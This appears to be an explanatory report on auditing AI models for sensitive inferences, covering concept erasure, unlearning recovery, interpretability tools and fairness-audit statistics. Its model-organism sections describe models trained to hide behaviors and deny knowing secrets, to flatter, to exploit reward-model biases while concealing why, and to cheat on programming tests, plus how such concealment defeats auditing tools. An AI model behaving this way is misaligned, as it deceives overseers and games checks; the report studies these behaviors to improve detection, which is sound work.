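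The best-known linear method comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It changes the internal states as little as possible while making their average the same for every group:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of internal numbers for one input and *μ* is the average list over all inputs. *W* rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from *x*. For an attribute with two values, this removes one direction from a space that may have hundreds of dimensions.

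The method comes with a mathematical guarantee for convex losses, including the one that logistic regression minimizes. If every group has the same average state, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than giving everyone the same answer, and the converse also holds. The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average state. When the average states are equal, the predictor gives every group the same output on average, and with a convex loss, varying the output around that average can't lower the expected loss.

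An erasure test needs a control, because removing any direction can damage a model. The auditor should also remove random directions and check that removing them has less effect. Keeping the original final classifier after erasure tests whether that classifier used the attribute. If the auditor trains a new one instead, the test is whether a classifier can do the job without the attribute, and the new classifier may find a substitute.

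### What erasure showed on chest X-rays

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar linear method on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They removed one attribute at a time from the internal states of six models, retrained the final classifiers and measured how much disease detection worsened.

| Attribute removed | AUC of a probe before removal | Average loss in AUC for detecting disease |
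|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three for a probe to read but mattered most for diagnosis. How strongly an attribute was associated with a disease explained about half of the variation in these losses, while how easily a probe could read the attribute added almost nothing. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the attributes most closely associated with the decision in local data, rather than those with the highest probe scores.

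Removing race barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. But much of the gap Kim and colleagues tried to remove may have been noise. It is the difference between the best and worst of four groups, so it would be above zero even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Using data from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.046 between the four groups they compared.

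The result for age was different. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to remove age, sex and race together from the internal states of two models, then trained new classifiers on the edited states. Before the removal, patients under 40 were more likely than the largest age group to have a disease that the classifier missed entirely. With the new classifiers, that gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points for one model and from 13.6 to 10.1 for the other. These figures come from only three training runs, but the first model's gap fell in every run. The results were too uncertain to show whether the gap between Black and White patients changed.

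This suggests that the original classifiers relied on age, or on something else the erasure removed with it. Age is also medically relevant, so removing it doesn't necessarily improve a classifier. The classifiers became slightly worse at diagnosis, by 0.01 to 0.02 in AUC, and for one model the gap for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points in their favor to 3.5 points against them.

### Why passing the same probe proves little

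After a developer erases an attribute, a linear probe that uses the same data as the erasure will fail by construction, even if the attribute is still easy to read in another way. The developer may offer this failure as proof that the attribute is gone, but it doesn't show that.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose that after erasure, one internal number is all that remains for each of 100 patients:

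| | Has the sensitive attribute | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 2 (40 patients) | 5 (10 patients) |
| Doesn't have the disease | −3 (10 patients) | 0 (40 patients) |

Both columns average 1, so the guarantee holds, and logistic regression will assign every patient a 50% probability of having the attribute. But anyone who notices that only patients with the attribute have the values 2 and −3 can classify all 100 patients correctly. Even a simple cut-off that labels everyone above 1 as having the attribute is right for 80 of them. The guarantee rules out a lower expected loss but still allows higher accuracy.

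Askari and Golnari's results show the same thing in real models. For one of them, the AUC before and after erasure was:

| Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Race | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A small neural network could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues similarly got AUCs of 0.97 for sex and 0.91 for race after removal. This also makes erasure a weaker test of whether a model uses an inference. If removing race linearly doesn't change a decision, a nonlinear part of the model could still be using what remains.

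An erased attribute can also remain readable among people with the same diagnosis. In the invented example, someone who knows that a patient has the disease can read the attribute by checking whether the number is 2 or 5. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If the attribute and the diagnosis are correlated, and the internal states still contain linear information about the diagnosis, erasing the attribute across the whole population leaves it linearly readable within at least one diagnosis group.

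He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, as the sensitive attribute. About 39% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others. After erasure, an attack using only the internal states was worse at detecting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone. An auditor using the diagnosis as a baseline would therefore have found no leak, even though the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis group. They propose removing the attribute separately within each group, which leaves only what the diagnosis already implies, at least for linear predictors.

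Stronger erasure methods target nonlinear patterns too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports cutting probe accuracy almost to chance, but this can mean keeping fewer dimensions of the internal states. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually, so that a developer can see how much useful information each step loses. However, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete removal. The auditor should therefore test the model after any erasure with probes that the developer didn't use during the erasure, including nonlinear ones.

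Erasing an attribute doesn't hide whose records the developer used, either. In Askari and Golnari's experiments, the AUC of a membership inference attack hardly changed, going from 0.907 to 0.913 for the most exposed model.

### Recovering what unlearning removed

Erasure edits a model's internal states, while unlearning changes its weights. A model may stop giving answers about the removed facts but still contain them, so retraining it briefly and seeing which answers return is a better check than only asking about those facts.

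The retraining must not teach the model the answers again. To prevent this, Deeb and Roger used facts that can't be inferred from one another in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. Since the retraining data didn't contain the test answers, most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

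Teaching material to a model that never learned it is much harder than restoring it after removal. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on data from which text about biological threats had been filtered out, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. That was over ten times the resistance that existing methods applied after training provided.

An auditor can adapt the retraining test to a sensitive inference by using a small set of people whose attribute is known. The auditor retrains the supposedly cleaned model on data about some of these people and tests it on the others, then does the same with a comparable model that never learned the inference. Both models may improve, because the new examples teach the pattern directly. If the cleaned model learns it from far fewer examples than the comparison model, the removal probably left much of the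 original knowledge in place.

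## Searching for inferences nobody has listed

Probes, paired inputs and erasure all test for an attribute the auditor has already named, and most require records of who has it. But a model can also learn correlations that nobody has named. Suppose a lender's model learns that customers who change their address, phone number and bank within a few weeks often miss payments. Some of these customers have just left a violent partner. The model would give them lower scores for something they have good reason to keep private. Article 9 doesn't list this attribute, and an auditor is unlikely to think of it or have labels for it.

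Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came across an unlisted inference in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation, which used a tool that translates internal states into text. Well before the model replied in Russian, the translations suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. In one conversation, this idea appeared in the translations before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a message translated into English with an answer left in the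 original language.

A person's first language is a strong clue to their ethnicity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to this result. But they had a visible symptom to start from, whereas a model that lowered someone's credit score because of the same inference would show none.

### What the open-ended methods return

An automated auditor is a language model instructed to investigate another model. It writes prompts, reads the replies, and writes more prompts to test its guesses about what is odd. It needs only black-box access and returns the conversations and a list of suspected problems. Its findings depend on the situations it starts from. Petri, a widely used auditing program, expands short descriptions of situations into whole conversations, but its standard descriptions are mostly about chances to commit serious sabotage. An audit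 for sensitive inferences would need different descriptions.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each of the audited model's internal states from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so it could in principle learn one for an attribute that nobody has thought of. The features come without names, so a person or another language model has to work out what each one represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

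Because there are too many features to read, the auditor needs a way to rank them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, use this formula:

score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of ordinary text on which the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of ordinary text scores 2 × ln(100), or 9.2. One with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all text scores only 3.5. This scoring removes features for things like punctuation, but it could also give a low score to a feature for something common, such as the user being a woman.

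Another concern, raised by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is that sparse autoencoders capture only concepts that appear often and directly in their own training data, and miss those that emerge from hints scattered over many documents. Sensitive inferences often emerge from such hints.

A simpler tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an internal state from an earlier layer to show which words the model would produce if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives the example of the word "cat" appearing midway through the computation. The resulting list of words is easy to read but can only show ideas that fit into a word or two.

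Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. The method doesn't require labels or training a second network, but it does require the original model.

### Translating internal states into text

The tool in the Russian case, a natural language autoencoder, returns whole sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under audit:

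1. One copy receives an internal state and writes a description of it, a few short paragraphs long.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the internal state.
3. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt state close to the original.

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it, so the first has a reason to include it. The measure of success is

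share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

Describing every state the same way would score 0, and perfect descriptions would score 1. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored 0.6 to 0.8. During training, the descriptions got better at revealing facts about users that the context implied, such as their gender or occupation.

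However, this procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true. They often contained false claims about the text, and more training didn't make these less frequent. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

If an internal state encodes only that the user is a nurse, the translator, itself a language model, might write that the user is a woman. The auditor would then attribute the translator's stereotype to the audited model, much as an auditor can credit a model with a task that only a powerful probe learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the translator could add information that the state doesn't contain.

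An auditor can check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the description of its internal state to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the state from each version and added the difference to the model's own state. This changed the rhyme about half the time. An auditor could change "woman" to "man" in the same way and see whether the model's advice changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a reason to run such checks on every method, since sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

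A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an internal state, such as which language the text is in. It suits an auditor who already has a suspicion, but it is weaker for open-ended search because the question suggests an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewording changed the scores of such tools by up to 10%.

Translation is also slow because it produces about 500 tokens of text for each internal state. The researchers found it impractical to translate every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor with a year of someone's messages would have to choose which parts to translate.

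### Why researchers plant secrets

An open-ended search has no complete list of the model's inferences to check its results against. If an auditor reports three unexpected inferences, nobody can tell whether the model makes only those three or hundreds more. A search that finds nothing could mean that there was nothing to find or that the method doesn't work.

Researchers therefore train a secret into a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know the secret, and count how often the auditor finds it. This lets them compare tools and, more importantly, count misses. Researchers call these test models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

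### The concealed-gender experiment

Cywiński and colleagues built a test model that comes unusually close to a case of sensitive inference. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions, on subjects such as health and lifestyle, whose right answers depend on the user's gender. Every answer suited a woman in one version and a man in another. No example stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it from the answers as a whole, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. They also used further examples to train the model to deny knowing the user's gender.

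To check that the model had learned the secret, the researchers asked new questions with two possible answers. The right answer depended on the user's gender, which the wording didn't hint at. The original Gemma did about as well as guessing. The fine-tuned model did far better, about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model, Gemma 3 4B. In each trial, it saw one exchange with the test model and the output of one tool, then made one guess. When the test model had refused a direct attempt to extract the secret, the exchange held no clue to the secret, so any success had to come from the tool's output.

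The best tools were black-box. They had the test model continue a text someone else had started instead of answering a question as an assistant, and with them the auditor named the right gender more than 90% of the time. This is a serious reason for caution about the black-box tests in earlier sections, because a model can deny an inference when asked and still reveal it in another format.

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder also helped, but less. A model that has learned to refuse can do so without drawing on the secret, so its internal states may have contained little information about it on many of these prompts. One variant of the logit lens also gave ambiguous results, sometimes producing words for both genders, which misled the auditor. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the original Gemma. It didn't help the auditor at all, so the tools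 were detecting something that the fine-tuning had added.

The result of over 90% depends heavily on what the auditor knew beforehand. The researchers told the auditor that the model had learned the user's gender and asked which of two it was, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The hard part of an open-ended search is realizing that gender is the inference to look for, and the researchers had already done that. Without the hint, an auditor might not notice that sensible health advice was meant for women. The test model also treated every user as the same gender, while a retailer's model has to make a new inference for each customer.

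### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave auditors a harder task. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and didn't tell the auditor what kind to look for. One version flatters every user, and another favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The behavior closest to a sensitive inference is that of a model that gives only positive feedback to users who are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

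Each behavior appears in four models because the researchers used two methods to teach it and two to train the model not to confess. They taught the behavior through either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it only good answers or by also penalizing confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since outperformed. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

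| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three ways of having the model continue a text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the internal states meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool was wrong in 42% of runs, even though the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. This error rate is a more realistic guide to open-ended search than the result of over 90% for gender, although the two experiments used different models and secrets.

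How the researchers planted the behavior mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and shown only good answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which was trained on demonstrations and penalized for confessing. The best tool, at 58.0% overall, scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two types trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the two trained on demonstrations.

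Tools that read or change a model's internal states raised the success rate on the easiest type of model from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models whose training had penalized confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An auditor who had tried the tools only on the easiest models would have recommended them for models on which they made audits less successful.

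### When a tool finds evidence and the auditor doesn't

Extra information can make an auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether each tool's output contained clues to the hidden behavior, and found that good clues often didn't lead to a correct answer. They give three reasons.

An auditor may fail to use a tool it has been given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, one of the three ways to have the model continue a text, the auditor never tried it. Other auditors used their tools too cautiously, for example by starting the model off with words it would probably have produced anyway. The helper model improved results mainly by doing this work automatically.

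A tool can also take an auditor's time away from a better method. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor discovered a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When it also had Petri's summaries, it did so in only 37, because it spent its time on the summaries and asked the model fewer questions. The summaries did help it discover a different behavior, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17. With the change meant to increase honesty, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated those instead.

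An auditor can get a relevant clue and still not think of the right idea. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was close, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. For the lender's model, a tool might return "new address", "new phone" and "new bank", and many auditors would write down "recently moved house" and look no further.

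Clues can work well when they point to something specific to test. On one model that is skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features concerned regulation and criticism of government. For the model that favors Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used internal states helped. But when the auditor had the model write messages as a user, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model.

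That last step is worth copying. Once a search has suggested an attribute, the auditor can name it, collect labels for it, and apply the earlier tests to people whose data was not used in the search.

### Partial explanations

An auditor who could explain everything a model computes wouldn't need to guess what to look for. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly pursued this kind of explanation, trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. One reason Lindsey gives for the shift is a concern that more of a model's reasoning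 will happen internally without appearing in its written output, which makes tools for inspecting internal states more urgent. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some evidence for translation comes from a test model trained to conceal something more complicated. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study that listed 52 biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor tools and asked it to find the common cause of these behaviors.

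With translations, the auditor could find the habits' common cause without seeing any training data. However, translations didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found, and a translator trained on a later layer never mentioned the cause. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, returning features for single habits, such as the chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. An auditor of sensitive inferences faces much the same difficulty, because it is usually easy to see the separate proxies but not what they reveal together.

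Some researchers still hope for complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable even in very large models, and that researchers misread the early evidence against this. Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in newer image networks, compared with almost none in an older network, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, auditors could read a model's neurons directly, but they would still have to notice when several harmless neurons combine into an inference about health.

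### Are planted secrets easier to find than learned correlations?

Success rates on test models are useful to an auditor only if planted secrets resemble the correlations a model picks up from ordinary data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well tools help to predict a model's behavior, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones. There are good reasons to expect success rates to be higher on natural behaviors, and also good reasons to expect them to be lower.

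Planting a secret in a model can leave traces that ordinary training wouldn't. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the gender model and another model that conceals a secret word only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased both models' internal states towards the secrets, and the tools that read those states did unrealistically well on the secret-word model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten unrelated examples for each relevant one.

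Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. An auditor using an activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1% of cases on average. The average was 10.8% when the researchers blended the habit into the developer's original training instead of adding it afterward, which is closer to how a real correlation arises. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the habit only by imitating another model's answers. Adding unrelated examples, the remedy in the gender experiment, made the habit harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

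The tools also did best when they could compare the test model with a version from before the planting. No such version exists for a correlation the model learned from ordinary data in the main stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier a behavior enters training, the harder it will be to detect, because it becomes more entangled with everything else the model learns. They haven't tested this, and their models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights.

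However, inferences from ordinary data may be easier to find than the secrets planted in test models. Researchers usually train test models to hide their secrets, but nobody trains a retailer's model to hide what it has inferred about pregnancy. A chatbot that has learned to guess people's ages may say so when asked. An inference from ordinary data may also affect many kinds of answers, which gives an auditor more chances to notice it than a planted behavior that appears only when a certain subject comes up.

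Planting a secret can also damage a model, which makes some tools work worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If that holds more widely, undamaged commercial models could be easier to interpret than the test models suggest.

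Wang and colleagues also built test models more relevant to discrimination. These answer medical questions with a planted bias: they favor a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor again tended to do better on the less damaged versions. In these models, though, the patient description includes the attribute that triggers the bias, so the experiment tests whether an auditor can find the use of a known attribute, not whether the auditor can find an inference.

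Planted secrets are probably harder to find than learned correlations by asking the model, because it was trained not to confess them, but easier to find by reading its internal states. They are also easier to find because someone described each secret in a sentence before planting it, so the auditor can work toward that description and the judge can compare the guess with it. No training method can remove this advantage. The pattern in the lender's data may have no such description. A fairer test would plant a correlation by changing which facts occur together in ordinary training records, leave out the training to conceal it, and tell the auditor nothing about the subject. The judge would then score the auditor on whether they could identify the customers the model marks down, whatever they called the pattern.

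## How many tests an audit needs, and how small an effect it can find

In AuditBench, the auditor with the best tool found the hidden behavior in 58% of runs. The researchers could measure this rate only because they had planted the behaviors themselves. For a test of a named attribute, an auditor can calculate the equivalent rate before starting, along with the detection limit, which is the smallest effect that an audit of that size and level of access would probably find.

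A clean result is hard to interpret without a detection limit. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that the same clean result can occur for at least three reasons: there is no disparity, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of one group and 55% of another. In any sample, the gap will differ somewhat from five points by chance, so the auditor has to choose two error rates. The significance level is the probability of reporting a gap when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the probability of reporting a gap when there is one of a given size, usually 80%. With equal numbers from each group, the auditor needs this many people in each:

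*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, and the constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. To detect a difference between approval rates of 50% and 55%, an audit needs about 1,560 people per group. For 50% and 52%, it needs about 9,800, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

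| People in each group | Smallest gap found with 80% power | Chance of finding a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 11% |
| 400 | 10 points | 29% |
| 1,560 | 5 points | 80% |
| 9,800 | 2 points | over 99% |

Small audits can also exaggerate the size of the gaps they detect. With 100 people per group, a measured gap has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant, so an audit that detected the five-point gap would report it as nearly three times its real size.

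In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023), Singh, Xia and colleagues give a version for groups of different sizes. If *s* is the first group's share of the sample, the total number of people needed is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*s* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *s*)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample needs about 40,000 people to detect the five-point gap. About 800 of them will belong to the group. This is enough, rather than 1,560, because the sample includes so many people from the other group that their approval rate is almost exactly known. Getting 1,560 people from the small group would require a random sample of 78,000.

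Recruiting from each group separately requires far fewer people, with 1,560 from each group and 3,120 in total. Singh and colleagues show that the total is smallest when each group's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, so an equal split isn't always best. If the model approves 50% of one group and 5% of the other, about 70% of the sample should come from the first group, where decisions vary more.

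Several common features of an audit change these numbers:

- **Error rates.** To compare how often a model misses a disease, the auditor can use only patients who have it. If 5% do, finding 1,560 ill patients in each group means testing about 31,000 people from each.
- **Wrong labels.** In the earlier lending example, label errors shrank a gap of 10 points to 7. Since the required sample depends on the square of the gap, errors of that size roughly double it.
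- **Paired inputs.** Suppose changing the name on an application turns a rejection into an approval in 6% of pairs and does the opposite in 1%. The net effect is again five points, but the auditor needs only a little over 200 pairs, because most of the variation between applicants cancels out.
- **A tolerance.** If the audit's standard allows a gap of two points, the auditor has to show that the gap exceeds two, not zero. For a true gap of five points, this raises the sample from 1,560 to about 4,300 per group.

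These tests are meant to detect unfairness, so failing to detect it doesn't show that a model is fair. Singh and colleagues note that a company auditing its own model might prefer to reverse the test and start by assuming that the gap is too large. The company would then need enough data to rule out a gap above the tolerance, and a small sample would make the test harder to pass.

### When 1,000 tests find nothing

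Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of a chatbot's replies and none reveals a user's religion. If the true rate of such replies is *p*, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the chatbot sends a million replies a day, up to about 3,000 of them could still reveal a user's religion.

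If an audit finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate of revealing replies is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a finding. If the auditor's method recognizes only half of the revealing replies, the limit after 1,000 clean tests doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

The tests also have to be independent. An auditor might write 20 questions and ask each of them 50 times. If the model always answers a given question the same way, the 1,000 answers count as only 20 tests, and the detection limit is about 14%.

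The 0.3% applies only to inputs like those tested. If the auditor drew the 1,000 conversations at random from last month's traffic, it applies to that traffic. It is much less useful if the auditor invented the conversations, because it then applies only to conversations that this auditor would invent. An auditor who deliberately writes difficult prompts may find more problems but can't convert the count into a rate for ordinary users. The result is also one-sided, like the lower bound on ε in a privacy audit, because no number of clean tests can prove that the model never reveals a user's religion.

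### Combinations of attributes

A model can accept women and men at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, while accepting only Black men and white women. Testing each attribute separately wouldn't reveal this, so auditors also need to test combinations. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of full combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024.

If an auditor tests all 1,024 combinations at the 5% level and the model is perfectly fair, about 51 will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 5%/1,024, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 4.06, which roughly triples the sample needed for each combination.

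Dividing the sample among so many groups increases the required sample size far more than the correction does. To find a five-point gap between one combination and everyone else, the auditor needs about 2,400 people with that combination. If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, that means about 2.5 million people in total. In practice some combinations are rarer than others, and testing the rarest would take an even larger total sample.

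A less strict correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any at all. Roy and colleagues used such a correction on simulated patient data with 15 attributes and 16 diseases. For each attribute, they counted the diseases in which its gap was significant. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, but 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest gap the test could detect. An audit's list of significant findings therefore partly reflects which groups were large enough to test.

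Some groups are so small that even if a model rejected every member, the result would not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many members of a group a model would have to reject to reach significance. For example, suppose a model rejects 80% of all applicants. If it rejects all 13 members of a small group, the chance of that without discrimination is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, which is not significant at the 5% level, so the auditor needs at least 14 members. With fewer, the audit report should say that the group was too small to test, because the test would find "no significant difference" whatever the model did.

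### Why searching every subgroup is hard

Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily check. Fifty give about a quadrillion, and continuous attributes such as age and income allow an unlimited number of groups. The search also has to exclude arbitrary groups, because every imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Auditors therefore search only groups with a reasonably simple description, such as "women over 60 with a disability".

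*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proves that even this restricted search is equivalent to a learning problem that theorists believe is intractable in the worst case. To see the link to learning, suppose a model accepts half of all applicants but only 30% of a group that makes up a fifth of them, so it accepts 55% of everyone else. Predicting "rejected" for the group and "accepted" for everyone else is then right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

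Conversely, if a rule based only on protected attributes predicts the model's decisions better than guessing, it divides people into two groups that the model accepts at different rates. Finding an unfairly treated subgroup is therefore essentially the same task as finding a simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance, even if no simple rule predicts them perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can do this in reasonable time for every dataset, even when the rules are as simple as a list of required attributes.

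The search may still be easy on the data an auditor has. Because the two tasks are equivalent on each dataset, any ordinary learning method that predicts the decisions well will also find an unfairly treated group. Kearns and colleagues tested a model that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly related to race.

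They then penalized the model during training for each unfairly treated group that the regression search found. The least restricted version was wrong about 12% of the time and had an unfairness score of 0.025. The most restricted version was wrong about 21% of the time, and the search found almost no unfairness in it. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time.

The score multiplies the gap in false-alarm rates by the group's share of the data, so 0.025 could mean a 10-point gap affecting a quarter of the data. This weighting makes the statistics manageable but can hide large gaps that affect small groups. In the version of the score for acceptance rates, a model that accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 2% of them scores only 0.01. An auditor concerned about a small minority should test that group directly.

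In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues applied the search to four datasets of 396 to 2,053 records. It often found unfairly treated subgroups in models that were fair on each attribute separately. But they searched the same data they used for training, so the study doesn't show how many of these subgroups would also be treated unfairly in new data. The search can also miss an unfairly treated subgroup, because it relies on regression, which isn't guaranteed to find one.

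The choice of statistical test also matters. *FairTree* (2026), which describes another subgroup search, compared two tests on simulated data. One had almost no power to detect moderate differences between groups, while the other detected a useful share of them. In samples of 500, the better test kept high power even when the minority group had only 100 members. These simulations involved only two groups, so an auditor searching thousands of combinations should expect much less power.

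### Choosing queries to save effort

The formulas so far assume that the auditor selects people at random. In active auditing, the auditor uses the answers already received to choose the next query. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method of this kind, called BAFA, for language models with black-box access. It estimates the difference in AUC between two groups:

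1. Query the model about a few people from each group.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce its answers closely. Train one to make the difference between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true difference should lie between the two.
3. Query the model about the cases on which the two small models disagree most, then repeat from step 2 until the range is narrow enough.

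Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which samples randomly from each group in proportion to its size. They tested both methods on a hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a large bias, and on GPT-4.1-mini, an older commercial model, which they asked to identify professors from short biographies. The table gives how many queries each method needed to bring the average error below a target.

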